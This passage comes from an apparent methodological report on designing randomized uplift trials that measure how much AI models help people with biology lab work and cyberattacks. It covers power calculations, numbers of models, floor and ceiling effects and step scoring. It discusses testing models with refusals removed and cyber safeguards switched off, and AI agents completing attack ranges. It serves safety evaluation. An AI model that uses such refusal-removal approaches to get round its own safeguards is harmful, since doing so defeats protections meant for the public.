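Researchers can remove the effect of refusals by testing versions of the models that don't refuse, as Anthropic did in its Claude 3 trial. Outsiders can make such a version of an open model themselves, but they need the developer to supply one for a closed model. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that one open model's persuasiveness changed between stages of post-training, so altering a model to stop it refusing may change it in other ways too.

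Removing refusals also means that the curve estimates what people could do if the safeguards failed. This is the right quantity for a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. A company that wants to know what people can do with its safeguarded product needs to test the ordinary version. Testing both versions would show how much the refusals prevent, but would require twice as many arms.

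Researchers can also vary capability within a single model. Many recent models can reason for a longer or shorter time before answering, and a trial can randomly assign participants to different limits on reasoning time. Because the model's weights, training and context length stay the same, this is the closest a trial can easily come to randomizing capability.

Varying the length of reasoning introduces its own confound, because participants wait longer for answers that take more reasoning. Researchers could delay the faster answers so that everyone waits equally long. The range of capability is also narrower than between generations, and extra reasoning probably improves a model's mathematics more than its knowledge of laboratory work. The method is still a useful check. If ten points of combined score add about as much uplift when they come from longer reasoning as when they come from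 a newer model, generation confounds are probably small. If the uplift differs, researchers know that something is wrong with the curve, but they can't identify the cause from this comparison.

Researchers could also test several models at each level of capability. Two models with nearly the same score, such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, add nothing to the range of doses, but the gap between their results would show how much models of similar capability can differ. Averaging their results would also make the curve depend less on the quirks of either model.

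Testing several models from each generation doesn't help with changes that a whole generation shares. If every 2026 model writes longer answers than every 2024 model, testing three of each leaves that difference in place. To detect its effect, researchers need models from different generations with the same combined score, such as a small new model and a large old one. If people do equally well with both, the generation probably matters little beyond capability.

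Whatever models they choose, researchers should allow for the remaining differences when they fit the curve. The 2024 persuasion trial did this with a model-level random effect. In simplified form, the equation for each model m is

result(m) = a + b × C(m) + u(m) + sampling error

where u(m) is the amount by which that model truly lies above or below the line. The sampling error shrinks as more people use the model, but u(m) doesn't. An analysis that leaves it out treats all the scatter around the line as sampling error, so with enough participants the slope looks far more certain than it is.

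Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that u(m) had a standard deviation of 0.98 points, about the effect of making a model 2.2 times as large. Even if they had known the line exactly, a new model of known size could easily have been 1.9 points above or below it.

The random effect gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty, but it can't remove bias, because it assumes that the other differences between models are unrelated to capability. If more capable models also write longer answers, the slope, b, will still include the benefit of the extra length. The size of the differences is also hard to estimate. With 24 models, the 95% interval for their standard deviation ran from 0.11 to 1.77 points, or from almost nothing to the effect of making a model four times as large. Recruiting more participants would narrow this interval up to a point, but narrowing it further would require more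 models.

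## How many participants and how many models are needed

In a dose-response trial, luck in who succeeds can hide the effect of the models if there are too few participants, and the quirks of individual models can distort the curve if there are too few models. Having too few participants has been the more common problem in studies of dangerous tasks, and the Active Site laboratory trial shows how it can happen even to a careful team.

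### What happened in the Active Site trial

The participants worked on five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Hong and colleagues call growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus the core sequence, because someone making a virus from scratch would need all three. The participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find their own methods and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

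Two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the samples and mixed those from the two arms so that the scorers couldn't guess the arm from the order of arrival. The preregistered main outcome was completing the whole core sequence.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
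| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

Every interval includes zero. Five participants in the control arm and four in the AI arm completed the core sequence. Active Site points out in its summary that one or two lucky people can change a result like that. Two more successes in the AI arm would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

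The best evidence of uplift is for growing cells. The AI arm's higher success rate just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and people with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02). Dropouts weakened the comparison, because only four of the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions grew the cells. Among the 128 who stayed, the success rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). But this comparison is only fair if AI didn't affect who stayed, and it was one of several that the researchers made without correcting for the number of tests.

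### Why 153 people were too few

Power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. To plan for a certain power, researchers have to guess the success rate in each arm. The number of people needed in each arm is then approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the success rate in the control arm and p₁ is the success rate in the AI arm. z₁ depends on the false-alarm rate the researchers will accept, and z₂ depends on the power they want. Active Site planned a one-sided test, which checks only whether AI helps, with a 5% false-alarm rate (z₁ = 1.645) and 90% power (z₂ = 1.282).

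From pilot simulations, the planners expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core sequence:

n = 2.927² × (0.153 + 0.241) / 0.216² ≈ 72

A slightly more exact version of the formula gives the planners' figure of about 75 per arm.

The planners expected 53% of the control arm to succeed at growing cells, and 55% did. They were far too optimistic about the other two core tasks, expecting 58.5% to assemble the DNA and 42% to produce the virus, when only 18% and 12% did. The forecasters surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* were also too optimistic.

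Now suppose AI doubles the true control rate of 6.6% to 13.2%. The formula gives

n = 2.927² × (0.062 + 0.115) / 0.066² ≈ 350

so the trial would have needed about 700 people instead of 153. At the wage of $25 an hour assumed earlier, the extra participants would cost more than $2 million, which is more than the whole original trial.

Detecting a doubling from 6.6% takes more participants mainly because the gap is only 6.6 points, while the planners were looking for a gap of 21.6 points. Other things equal, a gap a third as large needs about ten times as many people. Rare outcomes have a smaller variance, which reduces that to about five times as many.

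Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power using the control arm's actual success rate, 6.6%. The trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a rise to roughly 12%) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to roughly 17%). So if AI had nearly doubled the success rate, the trial would have missed the effect almost two times out of three.

A significant result from such a small trial would have been misleading too. With five successes in the control arm, the AI arm needed at least 13 to pass the researchers' significance test, which is a success rate about 2.6 times the control arm's. If AI really doubled success, the researchers could have reported either no significant effect or an exaggerated one.

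Many other uplift trials are no bigger. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues covered ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. The median was 110. A trial of that size, with participants split equally between two arms and given a task as hard as the core sequence, would have 90% power only if AI raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 27% or more.

### Choosing the smallest effect that matters

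Active Site chose its sample size based on the effect it expected. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend basing it on the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and suggest an uplift ratio of 5 as an example. They also recommend at least 95% power, because missing a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) pulls in the opposite direction. It recommends a false-alarm threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, on the grounds that early studies in a young field set precedents and researchers have many ways to analyse their data. This is what each choice costs when 6.6% of the control arm succeeds, using one-sided tests throughout:

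| True effect of AI | 5% false alarms, 90% power | 5% false alarms, 95% power | 0.5% false alarms, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles success, to 13.2% | 347 per arm | 438 per arm | 602 per arm |
| Triples success, to 19.8% | 109 per arm | 137 per arm | 189 per arm |
| Multiplies success by five, to 33% | 35 per arm | 44 per arm | 61 per arm |

The choice of effect size matters much more than the choice of threshold. The Active Site trial was large enough to detect a fivefold effect. But no model could have reached a ratio of 5 on growing cells, because more than half of the control arm succeeded at that task. Evaluators would do better to decide what success rate with AI would worry them and calculate the sample size from that.

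Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument about false alarms in misuse trials. A false alarm may lead a company to add safeguards it didn't need, or to run another trial. Since budgets are limited, a stricter significance threshold mostly means more missed effects. Under the planners' assumptions, a threshold of 0.005 would have cut the Active Site trial's power from 90% to about 65%. Researchers can guard against flexible analysis by registering their analysis plans in advance, as both papers recommend.

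Corrections for multiple tests have the same drawback. A Bonferroni correction divides the false-alarm threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, it reduces a test's power from 80% to about 37%. Vaccaro and colleagues advise reporting results both with and without corrections, because strict ones can hide real risks.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes an Amazon team's trial in which 527 non-experts, in groups of 35 to 49, wrote plans for simulated attacks in four domains. The team took the stricter approach of calling an uplift "material" only if a score improved significantly after a Bonferroni correction and also rose by at least 10% of its scale. Both conditions had to hold for people writing plans from scratch and for people revising earlier plans. Only the radiological domain met this standard.

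If the true gain is exactly 10% of the scale, random error will put the observed gain below the required 10% about half the time, however many people take part. Requiring two comparisons to pass makes a miss even more likely. The team partly offset this by testing many scores and counting a domain if any one of them passed. Even so, a domain that failed may have had a true gain near the threshold.

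Some researchers care less about the average person than about the rare one who succeeds. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests at least 100 people in the AI arm as a reasonable starting point for detecting a success that occurs about 1% of the time. But 100 people would produce at least one success only 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). For a 95% chance, researchers need 299 people in the AI arm. They also need a control arm big enough to show that these successes wouldn't happen without AI.

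### When a trial can support a claim of safety

A trial with only three participants would probably miss real uplift, so failing to find uplift doesn't show that there is none. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore asks evaluators to report what an uplift trial does and doesn't have the statistical power to show.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing for claims of safety. Before the trial, researchers set the largest effect they would consider harmless. Afterwards, they run two one-sided tests, the first to rule out effects above that limit and the second to rule out effects below the negative of that limit. A company that wants to show its model is safe mainly needs the first test.

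In the Active Site trial, the 95% interval for the core sequence's risk ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so we can reject a tripling of success but not a doubling. The interval for the risk difference ended at 6.9 percentage points, which would slightly more than double the control group's 6.6% success rate. The ratio's upper limit allows a larger increase because the true control rate may be below 6.6%, in which case the same gain in points would be a larger multiple. A company could pick whichever measure looked safer, so it should commit to one in advance.

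If a model has no effect, showing that its uplift is below a limit M takes about as many people as detecting an effect of size M. With a control rate of 6.6%, a limit of 6.6 percentage points and 95% power, the trial needs about 310 people per arm. If the model has a true effect d, the formula's denominator becomes (M − d)². A true gain of 3.3 points, half the limit, raises the requirement to about 1,500 people per arm.

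The same reasoning applies to a flat dose-response curve, such as the one for quality in Merali's 2025 trial. Before concluding that better models don't help, researchers should show that the slope is below a limit they set in advance.

### Getting more information from each person

Researchers can also gain statistical power by using more of the data from each participant. The core sequence measure reduces eight weeks of work to a single yes or no, and the result was no for 144 of the 153 participants.

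After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It allows for differences in skill between participants and assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so the results on one task inform the estimates for the rest. The estimated risk ratio for the core sequence is 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a new task of the same general kind, the model predicts a ratio of 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 85.5% probability that AI helps.

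On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, the pooled interval for the core sequence is about half as wide as the raw one. Narrowing it that much through recruitment alone would take about four times as many people. Pooling also moved the estimate from below 1 to above 1, because the AI arm did better on most of the individual tasks. However, some of the extra precision comes from assuming that the effects on different tasks are related, so the pooled figure deserves less weight if help with growing cells is a poor guide to help with assembling DNA.

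Adding tasks also has diminishing returns, because people who do well on one task tend to do well on others. If each person does k tasks and the correlation between any two results is ρ, the variance of the person's average result is

σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

where σ² is the variance of a single result. The planners assumed a correlation of 0.4 between growing cells and producing virus. If that held for all five tasks, the average would have 52% of the variance of one result. Five tasks would then be worth about as much as doubling the number of participants, not multiplying it by five.

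The actual results also suggest that success on one task is strongly correlated with success on the others. Multiplying the control arm's success rates on the three core tasks gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of its participants completed all three. Part of the reason is that participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce virus.

Scoring the steps within a task captures progress by people who never finish it. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after liquid handling into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI arm than of the other arm reached every step except the final step of assembling DNA. When the researchers modelled how far people got in each task, the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96%.

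Twenty-one out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are far from independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through to later steps. The first steps were also easy, such as starting the task or requesting materials. AI might encourage people to start without making them more likely to finish. Step scores can also be wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that of the 56 people in the AI arm recorded as passing one step, only 33 had passed it.

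Researchers planning a dose-response trial should still score individual steps, because if they count only completed tasks, they may have to fit a curve to a handful of successes. They also need to check that when people get further with one model than with another, they are also more likely to finish. Otherwise, the curve may show only that better models help people get started.

### Dividing participants among several models

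In a dose-response trial, the main quantity to estimate is usually the slope. If all the scatter comes from differences between participants, the variance of the estimated slope is

σ² / (N × S)

N is the number of participants using AI. S is the spread of the doses, measured as the average squared distance between each participant's dose and the mean dose. A trial with a wider range of models therefore needs fewer participants. Doubling the range quadruples S and cuts the number of participants needed to a quarter.

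Take an invented trial with models that score 130, 140, 150 and 160 on a combined capability scale. Success rises by one percentage point for each point of score, or 30 percentage points from the weakest model to the strongest. The variance of individual results is 0.22, a typical value for a yes-or-no outcome with success rates between 20% and 50%. For 90% power with a one-sided 5% test, the trial needs this many people, not counting the control arm:

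| Share of participants at 130 / 140 / 150 / 160 | Spread | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 0 / 0 / 50% | 225 | 84 |
| 40% / 10% / 10% / 40% | 185 | 102 |
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 125 | 151 |
| 0 / 50% / 50% / 0 | 25 | 754 |

Dividing people evenly among the four models takes 1.8 times as many participants (225/125) as using only the two extremes. The reason to include the middle models is that nobody is certain the curve is a straight line, and a trial with only two models can't reveal a bend.

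A bend is much harder to detect than a slope. Suppose success rises from 20% with the weakest model to 50% with the strongest, and a model halfway between them gives 40% instead of the 35% on a straight line. Even with the best split for detecting that bend, which assigns half the participants to the middle model and a quarter to each extreme, the trial needs about 3,000 people. The bend is 5 points high and the total rise is 30, so detecting the bend takes (30/5)² = 36 times as many people as detecting the rise.

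With 300 people, the same trial could reliably detect a bend only if it were about 16 points or more, which would require the success rate to stop rising by the middle model. A trial of ordinary size can therefore detect a curve that has completely flattened, but probably not one that is starting to flatten, which is the more important case for forecasting.

Splitting participants evenly across the models is a reasonable compromise when researchers don't know the shape of the dose-response curve. It makes the slope estimate somewhat less precise, but it gives every model enough participants to reveal a large departure from a straight line.

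The control arm should be larger than the others because every model's uplift is measured against it. If K models share one control arm, the comparisons with it are most precise when the control arm has √K times as many people as each model's arm. With four models and 150 people in total, that means 50 in the control arm and 25 with each model.

Comparing the curves of two groups, such as novices and experts, also requires a large sample. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, testing such an interaction takes about four times as many participants as testing a main effect. That figure applies when the difference between the two slopes is as large as the average slope. If the difference is half as large, the trial needs sixteen times as many participants as a test of the main effect.

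### The limit set by the number of models

So far, the calculations assume that every model lies exactly on the curve. The persuasion trials showed that models don't. Let τ be the standard deviation of the models' true distances from the line. If K models each have the same number of participants, the variance of the slope becomes

τ² / (K × S) + σ² / (N × S)

However many people take part, the variance can't fall below the first term, τ²/(K × S).

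The next table uses the invented trial, where the true slope is 1 percentage point of success per point of score, and assumes that τ is 5 percentage points. It gives the standard error of the slope when researchers spread the participants evenly over 4, 8 or 16 models, with equal numbers of models at each of the four scores.

| People using AI | 4 models | 8 models | 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
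| 150 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 600 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 1,500 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Unlimited | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Adding models hardly helps in a trial with 150 people, because most of the error comes from variation among participants. It helps a great deal in larger trials. For example, a trial that divides 600 people among eight models estimates the slope more precisely than one that divides 1,500 people among four.

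The two sources of error are equal when each model has σ²/τ² participants, which is 88 in this example. Beyond that point, adding models reduces the error more than adding participants to the existing models. This threshold depends heavily on τ, which nobody has measured for a dangerous task. If τ were 10 points, the threshold would fall to 22 participants per model.

The standard errors also understate the uncertainty that comes from using few models. Researchers have to estimate τ from the scatter of the models around the line, and four models are too few to estimate it precisely. A 95% interval for four models therefore extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the estimate, instead of the usual 2. Even with unlimited participants, a typical interval would run from 0.04 to 1.96, which includes both uplift that barely rises with capability and uplift that rises at almost twice the true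 rate. With eight models the interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.4, and with sixteen from about 0.8 to 1.2.

On these assumptions, four models are enough to fit a curve but too few to estimate its slope reliably, and eight is a sensible minimum. Merali's translation trial had 13 models and the two persuasion trials had 19 and 24, so all three meet that minimum. No published trial of biology or cyberattacks has tested close to eight models.

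Testing eight models with 88 people each would take 704 participants, plus about 250 in the control arm. In a laboratory trial as long as Active Site's, wages alone would come to about $3.7 million, roughly twice the cost of that entire trial. Even with that many participants, the 95% interval for the slope would run from about 0.45 to 1.55. Short computer tasks make a trial of this size affordable, but they leave out the hands-on work that most novices failed at. One possible compromise is to test all the models on short tasks and two or three of them in the laboratory.

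Eight models may also provide less information than the formula implies. The formula treats each model's distance from the line as independent of the others', but models from the same company share training data and methods and often behave alike. If four Claude models all explain laboratory work unusually well, testing a fifth adds little information about models in general. Researchers should choose models from several companies and cover the whole range of capability at each. If one company supplied all the strong models and another all the weak ones, the slope would partly measure the difference between the companies.

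## Tasks that are too hard or too easy: the cyberattack trial

A trial can have enough participants and models and still produce a useless curve if nearly everyone fails the task or nearly everyone succeeds. Nearly everyone failed the tasks in RAND's cyberattack trial, but within months the same tasks were becoming too easy.

UK AISI commissioned the trial to learn how much AI helps attackers who aren't experts. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people of differing skill three attack chains. Each chain was a series of linked questions that add up to a complete attack. The chains covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws in software. Participants had eight hours, and half of them had AI chatbots, drawn from five models that included Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-5.

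Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. The estimates for completing a chain were generally not statistically significant, and a rough calculation shows why. If 78 of the participants were novices, half of them had AI, and AI raised their completion rate from 30% to 48%, the 95% interval for that gain would run from about −3 to 39 points. The 13-point gap between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain would be even less certain, at about 30 points either way, so the trial is only weak evidence that novices benefit more.

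Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. Such gains can almost vanish by the end of a chain. If AI raises the share of people who pass the first question from 50% to 75%, and 4% of those who pass go on to finish with or without AI, completion rises from 2% to 3%. A trial with 90% power would need about 60 people per arm to detect the gain on the first question and about 4,200 per arm to detect the gain in completion.

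Refusals also held people back. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up messages. But refusals can't fully explain the failures on the harder chains, because the other half of the AI arm met no refusals and nearly all of them failed too.

### One set of models, three curves

A floor effect is the loss of information when nearly everyone fails, and a ceiling effect is the same loss when nearly everyone succeeds. Both can be seen in an invented trial where four models score 130, 140, 150 and 160 on a combined capability scale. A participant's chance of success follows the S-shaped curve used earlier for benchmarks:

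chance of success = σ((capability − difficulty) / 5)

The easy task has a difficulty of 125, the medium task 145 and the hard task 170. The last row is for a model that nobody has built yet.

| Capability of the model | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 140 | 95% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 150 | 99% | 73% | 2% |
| 160 | 99.9% | 95% | 12% |
| 170 (future) | 100% | 99% | 50% |

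The models and the people are the same in every column. Someone who saw only the easy task would conclude that models stopped helping after 140. With only the hard task, they would think models hardly helped until 160. A straight line through the last two hard-task results would predict 22% for the next model, when the true figure is 50%. The medium task shows the differences between the tested models well, but its results are already so close to the maximum that it can barely measure any further gain from the next model.

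The hard task is even less informative with a realistic number of participants. If 25 people use each model, there is a 59% chance that nobody succeeds with any of the three weaker models, even though each person's chance of success is more than fifty times higher with the third model than with the first. The RAND trial had this problem on its harder chains, where completion rates could not have shown that GPT-5 was more useful than Sonnet 3.7, even if the difference had been large.

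The information one person's result gives about a small change in capability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. It is greatest when p is 50%. At 1% or 99% it is about 25 times smaller, so a trial needs about 25 times as many people for the same precision. Between 20% and 80% it stays above 60% of its maximum, so that is a sensible range to aim for.

### From the floor to the ceiling

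In 2026, Sperisen and colleagues had Claude Code solve all of the RAND challenges for less than $20 in model use. If RAND repeated the trial with such agents, most participants in the AI arm would probably finish every chain, and the challenges would no longer distinguish between strong models. The challenges were too hard for people using August 2025 chatbots and too easy for April 2026 agents, but both the models and the software had changed in between.

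In the rerun, one model used progress that another model had already made on the target system. Researchers who reuse a test environment have to reset it completely, or a later participant may start several steps ahead.

UK AISI's tests of models working alone show the same progression in more detail. One of its cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks), called The Last Ones, is the 32-step corporate attack mentioned earlier. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released over 18 months, and The Decoder reported later results. A token budget limits how much text a model can process during an attempt.

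| Model | Token budget | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

The number of complete attacks showed no progress from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.6 completed almost six times as many steps on the same budget. UK AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview then completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

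The change was more abrupt on a harder range. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A dose-response curve drawn from these completions would have points only at 0% and 100%, so it could not show whether the rise was gradual or sudden.

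### Why long chains rise late

Suppose an attack has ten steps that a person must pass in order, and the chance of passing each step is p, independently of the others. The chance of completing the attack is p¹⁰. The average number of steps passed before the first failure is p(1 − p¹⁰)/(1 − p).

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps passed | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6% |
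| 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 7.6 | 59.9% |

Raising p from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 8 percentage points to the completion rate, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 24. The rate doesn't reach 50% until p is about 0.93. An evaluator who tracked only completions would see little change for a long time and then a steep rise, even though people were improving steadily at every step.

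How steep this looks depends on the capability scale. If each step follows the S-shaped curve in the invented trial above, the success rate on a single step rises from 5% to 95% over about 29 points of capability. The ten-step chain makes the same rise over about 21 points, so its curve is only somewhat steeper. The delay is a bigger change: the chain reaches 50% about 13 points later than a single step does, or about a year later at the frontier's pace since late 2024.

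Real steps are rarely equally hard, and one bottleneck can keep the completion rate for the whole chain near zero. If nine steps have a 90% chance of success and one has a 5% chance, about 2% of people finish. Raising the nine easier steps to 99% increases completion to only about 5%, while raising the bottleneck to 50% instead increases it to 19%. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing measurement on such bottlenecks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

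Steps are rarely independent either. People differ in skill, so someone who passes one step is more likely to pass the next. If half the participants pass each step 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, the average pass rate on the first step is still 70%, but 30% of people complete the chain, instead of the 2.8% expected if the steps were independent.

Retries can also raise completion rates. If people can try each step twice and fail only through bad luck, a 70% chance of passing a step becomes 91%, and the chance of completing ten steps rises from 2.8% to 39%. A second try doesn't help someone who has misunderstood the problem. Time limits lower completion rates and make later steps depend on earlier ones, because hours lost on an early step aren't available later.

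One way to allow for such links is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) uses one to describe attacks without AI. The paper then estimates how much AI would change the factors in the model, using benchmark scores and, for one scenario, a structured survey of experts. Trials that score each step could replace some of those estimates with measurements.

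### A trial where the middle step was informative

*Beyond Automation*, the penetration-testing trial with 20 matched pairs, avoided a floor effect. Participants had eight hours to attack a network with an outer zone that anyone could reach and internal networks reachable only through that zone. They had no single goal, and experts graded each security flaw they demonstrated from 1 point, for information with no real impact, to 8 points, for complete control of a system.

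| Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the outer zone | 100% | 100% |
| Demonstrated a flaw in the internal network | 15% | 65% |
| Average number of flaws demonstrated | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 |

If the researchers had counted only break-ins to the outer zone, they would have found an uplift of zero, because everyone succeeded. Reaching the internal network was difficult without AI and feasible with it, and the uplift there was 50 percentage points. With 20 people in each arm, the 95% interval is wide, at roughly 24 to 76 points, but well above zero. The person with AI also had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs.

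The contrast with RAND's trial shows how much a trial can gain from a stage of intermediate difficulty. It doesn't show that uplift grew over time, because the people and the target also differed. *Beyond Automation* used a newer model and an agent that could run commands, and the researchers chose the model partly because it rarely refused requests during authorized testing.

Other controlled cyber trials have covered defence. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave 34 people a phishing task and 24 people an intrusion-detection task. AI help reduced false alarms about phishing emails and the number of intrusions people missed. Participants who judge many separate items can get partial credit, so their scores are less likely to cluster at the bottom of the scale than scores on a single attack chain.

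Hacking contests offer far more data, but without randomization. Most are "capture the flag" contests, in which a team proves it has broken into a system by submitting a hidden piece of text. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) notes that this gives a clear criterion for success. In one contest with 958 human teams and 120 AI teams under human oversight, about 73% of the AI teams and 46% of the human teams solved at least one challenge, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The organiser, Hack The Box, reports that the AI advantage was largest on medium-difficulty challenges, at 3.89 times.

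A ceiling on success rates could explain the smaller ratio on easy challenges, but not the smaller ratio on hard ones. If success rates rise with ability along an S-shaped curve, a fixed gain in ability multiplies a low rate by more than a high one, so the ratio should be larger on hard challenges. Either AI helped less with the hardest challenges, or the human teams that solved them were unusually good.

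The people who enter with AI may also be unusually skilled. At a later Hack The Box event, 54 teams had registered AI agents, and 33 of those teams finished in the top 100. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* observes that the people who used AI were those who needed help least. Fitting a curve to contest results would therefore count their skill as uplift from AI.

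### Building a ladder of tasks

The most direct remedy is to set tasks at several levels of difficulty. For every model in the trial, and for the control arm, at least one task should have an expected success rate between about 20% and 80%. Neighbouring levels should be close enough in difficulty that at least one arm gives useful results on both. Researchers can then place all the tasks on one scale with the method that Ho and colleagues used to link benchmarks.

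The trial should include tasks harder than the best current model can help people complete, because the next trial will need them. Adding these tasks is expensive in cybersecurity. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders who detect and counter attacks. Such tests cost more to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. Each added task also takes up participants' time, so a trial with a fixed budget will have fewer results per task.

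Researchers can get more rungs from a single task by scoring its steps. Several people interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended this for complex tasks. The result is then ordinal, meaning that it has an order but not necessarily equal gaps, such as the furthest step each person reached. A standard way to fit a curve to such results is the proportional-odds model:

log odds of reaching at least step j = aⱼ + b × capability

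Each step has its own constant, aⱼ, because later steps are harder to reach. All the steps share one slope, b, so people who stop early and people who nearly finish both help to estimate it. Sharing a slope means assuming that capability raises the odds of reaching every step by the same factor. RAND's finding of early gains is a reason to doubt this, so researchers should also fit a separate slope for each step and check whether the slopes shrink towards the end.

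Measuring time to completion helps most when nearly everyone finishes the task, because better models may still help people finish sooner. RAND found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though neither result was statistically significant.

Comparing only the people who finish can be misleading. For example, ten people might finish in four hours each without AI. With AI, those ten might take two hours each, while ten others who would otherwise have failed take six. Finishers would average four hours either way, so AI would seem to save no time even though it helped all twenty people. Survival analysis, a set of methods from medicine, avoids this by including the people who don't finish and recording them as still working when time ran out.

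Before the main trial, a pilot should check that people without AI sometimes succeed at the easiest task and that people with the strongest model sometimes fail at the hardest. But a small pilot gives only a rough estimate of success rates. If none of ten people succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested using AI agents as extra pilot participants. This is almost free at RAND's prices, and if an agent solves every task alone, that is good evidence that the tasks are too easy for people who have that agent. An agent's failure is much weaker evidence that a task is too hard. In *Beyond Automation*, the model never got into the internal network on its own, but 13 of the 20 people who used it did.

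### Whether partial progress predicts completion

The main objection to scoring steps is that people may get further without becoming any more likely to finish. For example, the same lone agent in *Beyond Automation* scored 76 points by demonstrating 22 flaws, more points than the average person with AI, but never left the outer zone. In the biology trial of Hong and colleagues, people with AI likewise got further on most steps without completing the core sequence more often.

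UK AISI's results are more encouraging. The average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose for well over a year before any model finished it, so counting steps gave earlier warning than counting completions. A simple chain model also roughly matches the later results. If all 32 steps were equally hard, independent and done in order, about 21% of attempts would succeed at an average of 16 steps, and about 46% at an average of 22. Opus 4.6, which averaged 16, had no successes, and Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, had 3 in 10. Both results are lower than predicted, as they would be if the last steps were the hardest, but with so few attempts the difference could be luck. The models also worked alone, whereas people can get tired, run out of time or give up.

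*Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, questions whether completion is the right standard. It criticizes early evaluations for an "autonomy-first bias" and argues that AI becomes dangerous when it makes the hardest parts of an attack cheap enough to use widely. This argument is strong for skilled attackers, who can do the remaining steps themselves or pay someone else to, but weak for novices working alone, who gain little from reaching a step they can't pass.

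To check the link between steps and completion within a trial, researchers need at least one task that a fair number of people finish. They can then compare how often people who reached the same step with different models went on to finish the task. If people with the stronger model finish less often from there, the model may be helping less skilled people get that far, and a projection based on steps will overstate how many of them will succeed.

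## The gap between what a model can do and what people get from it

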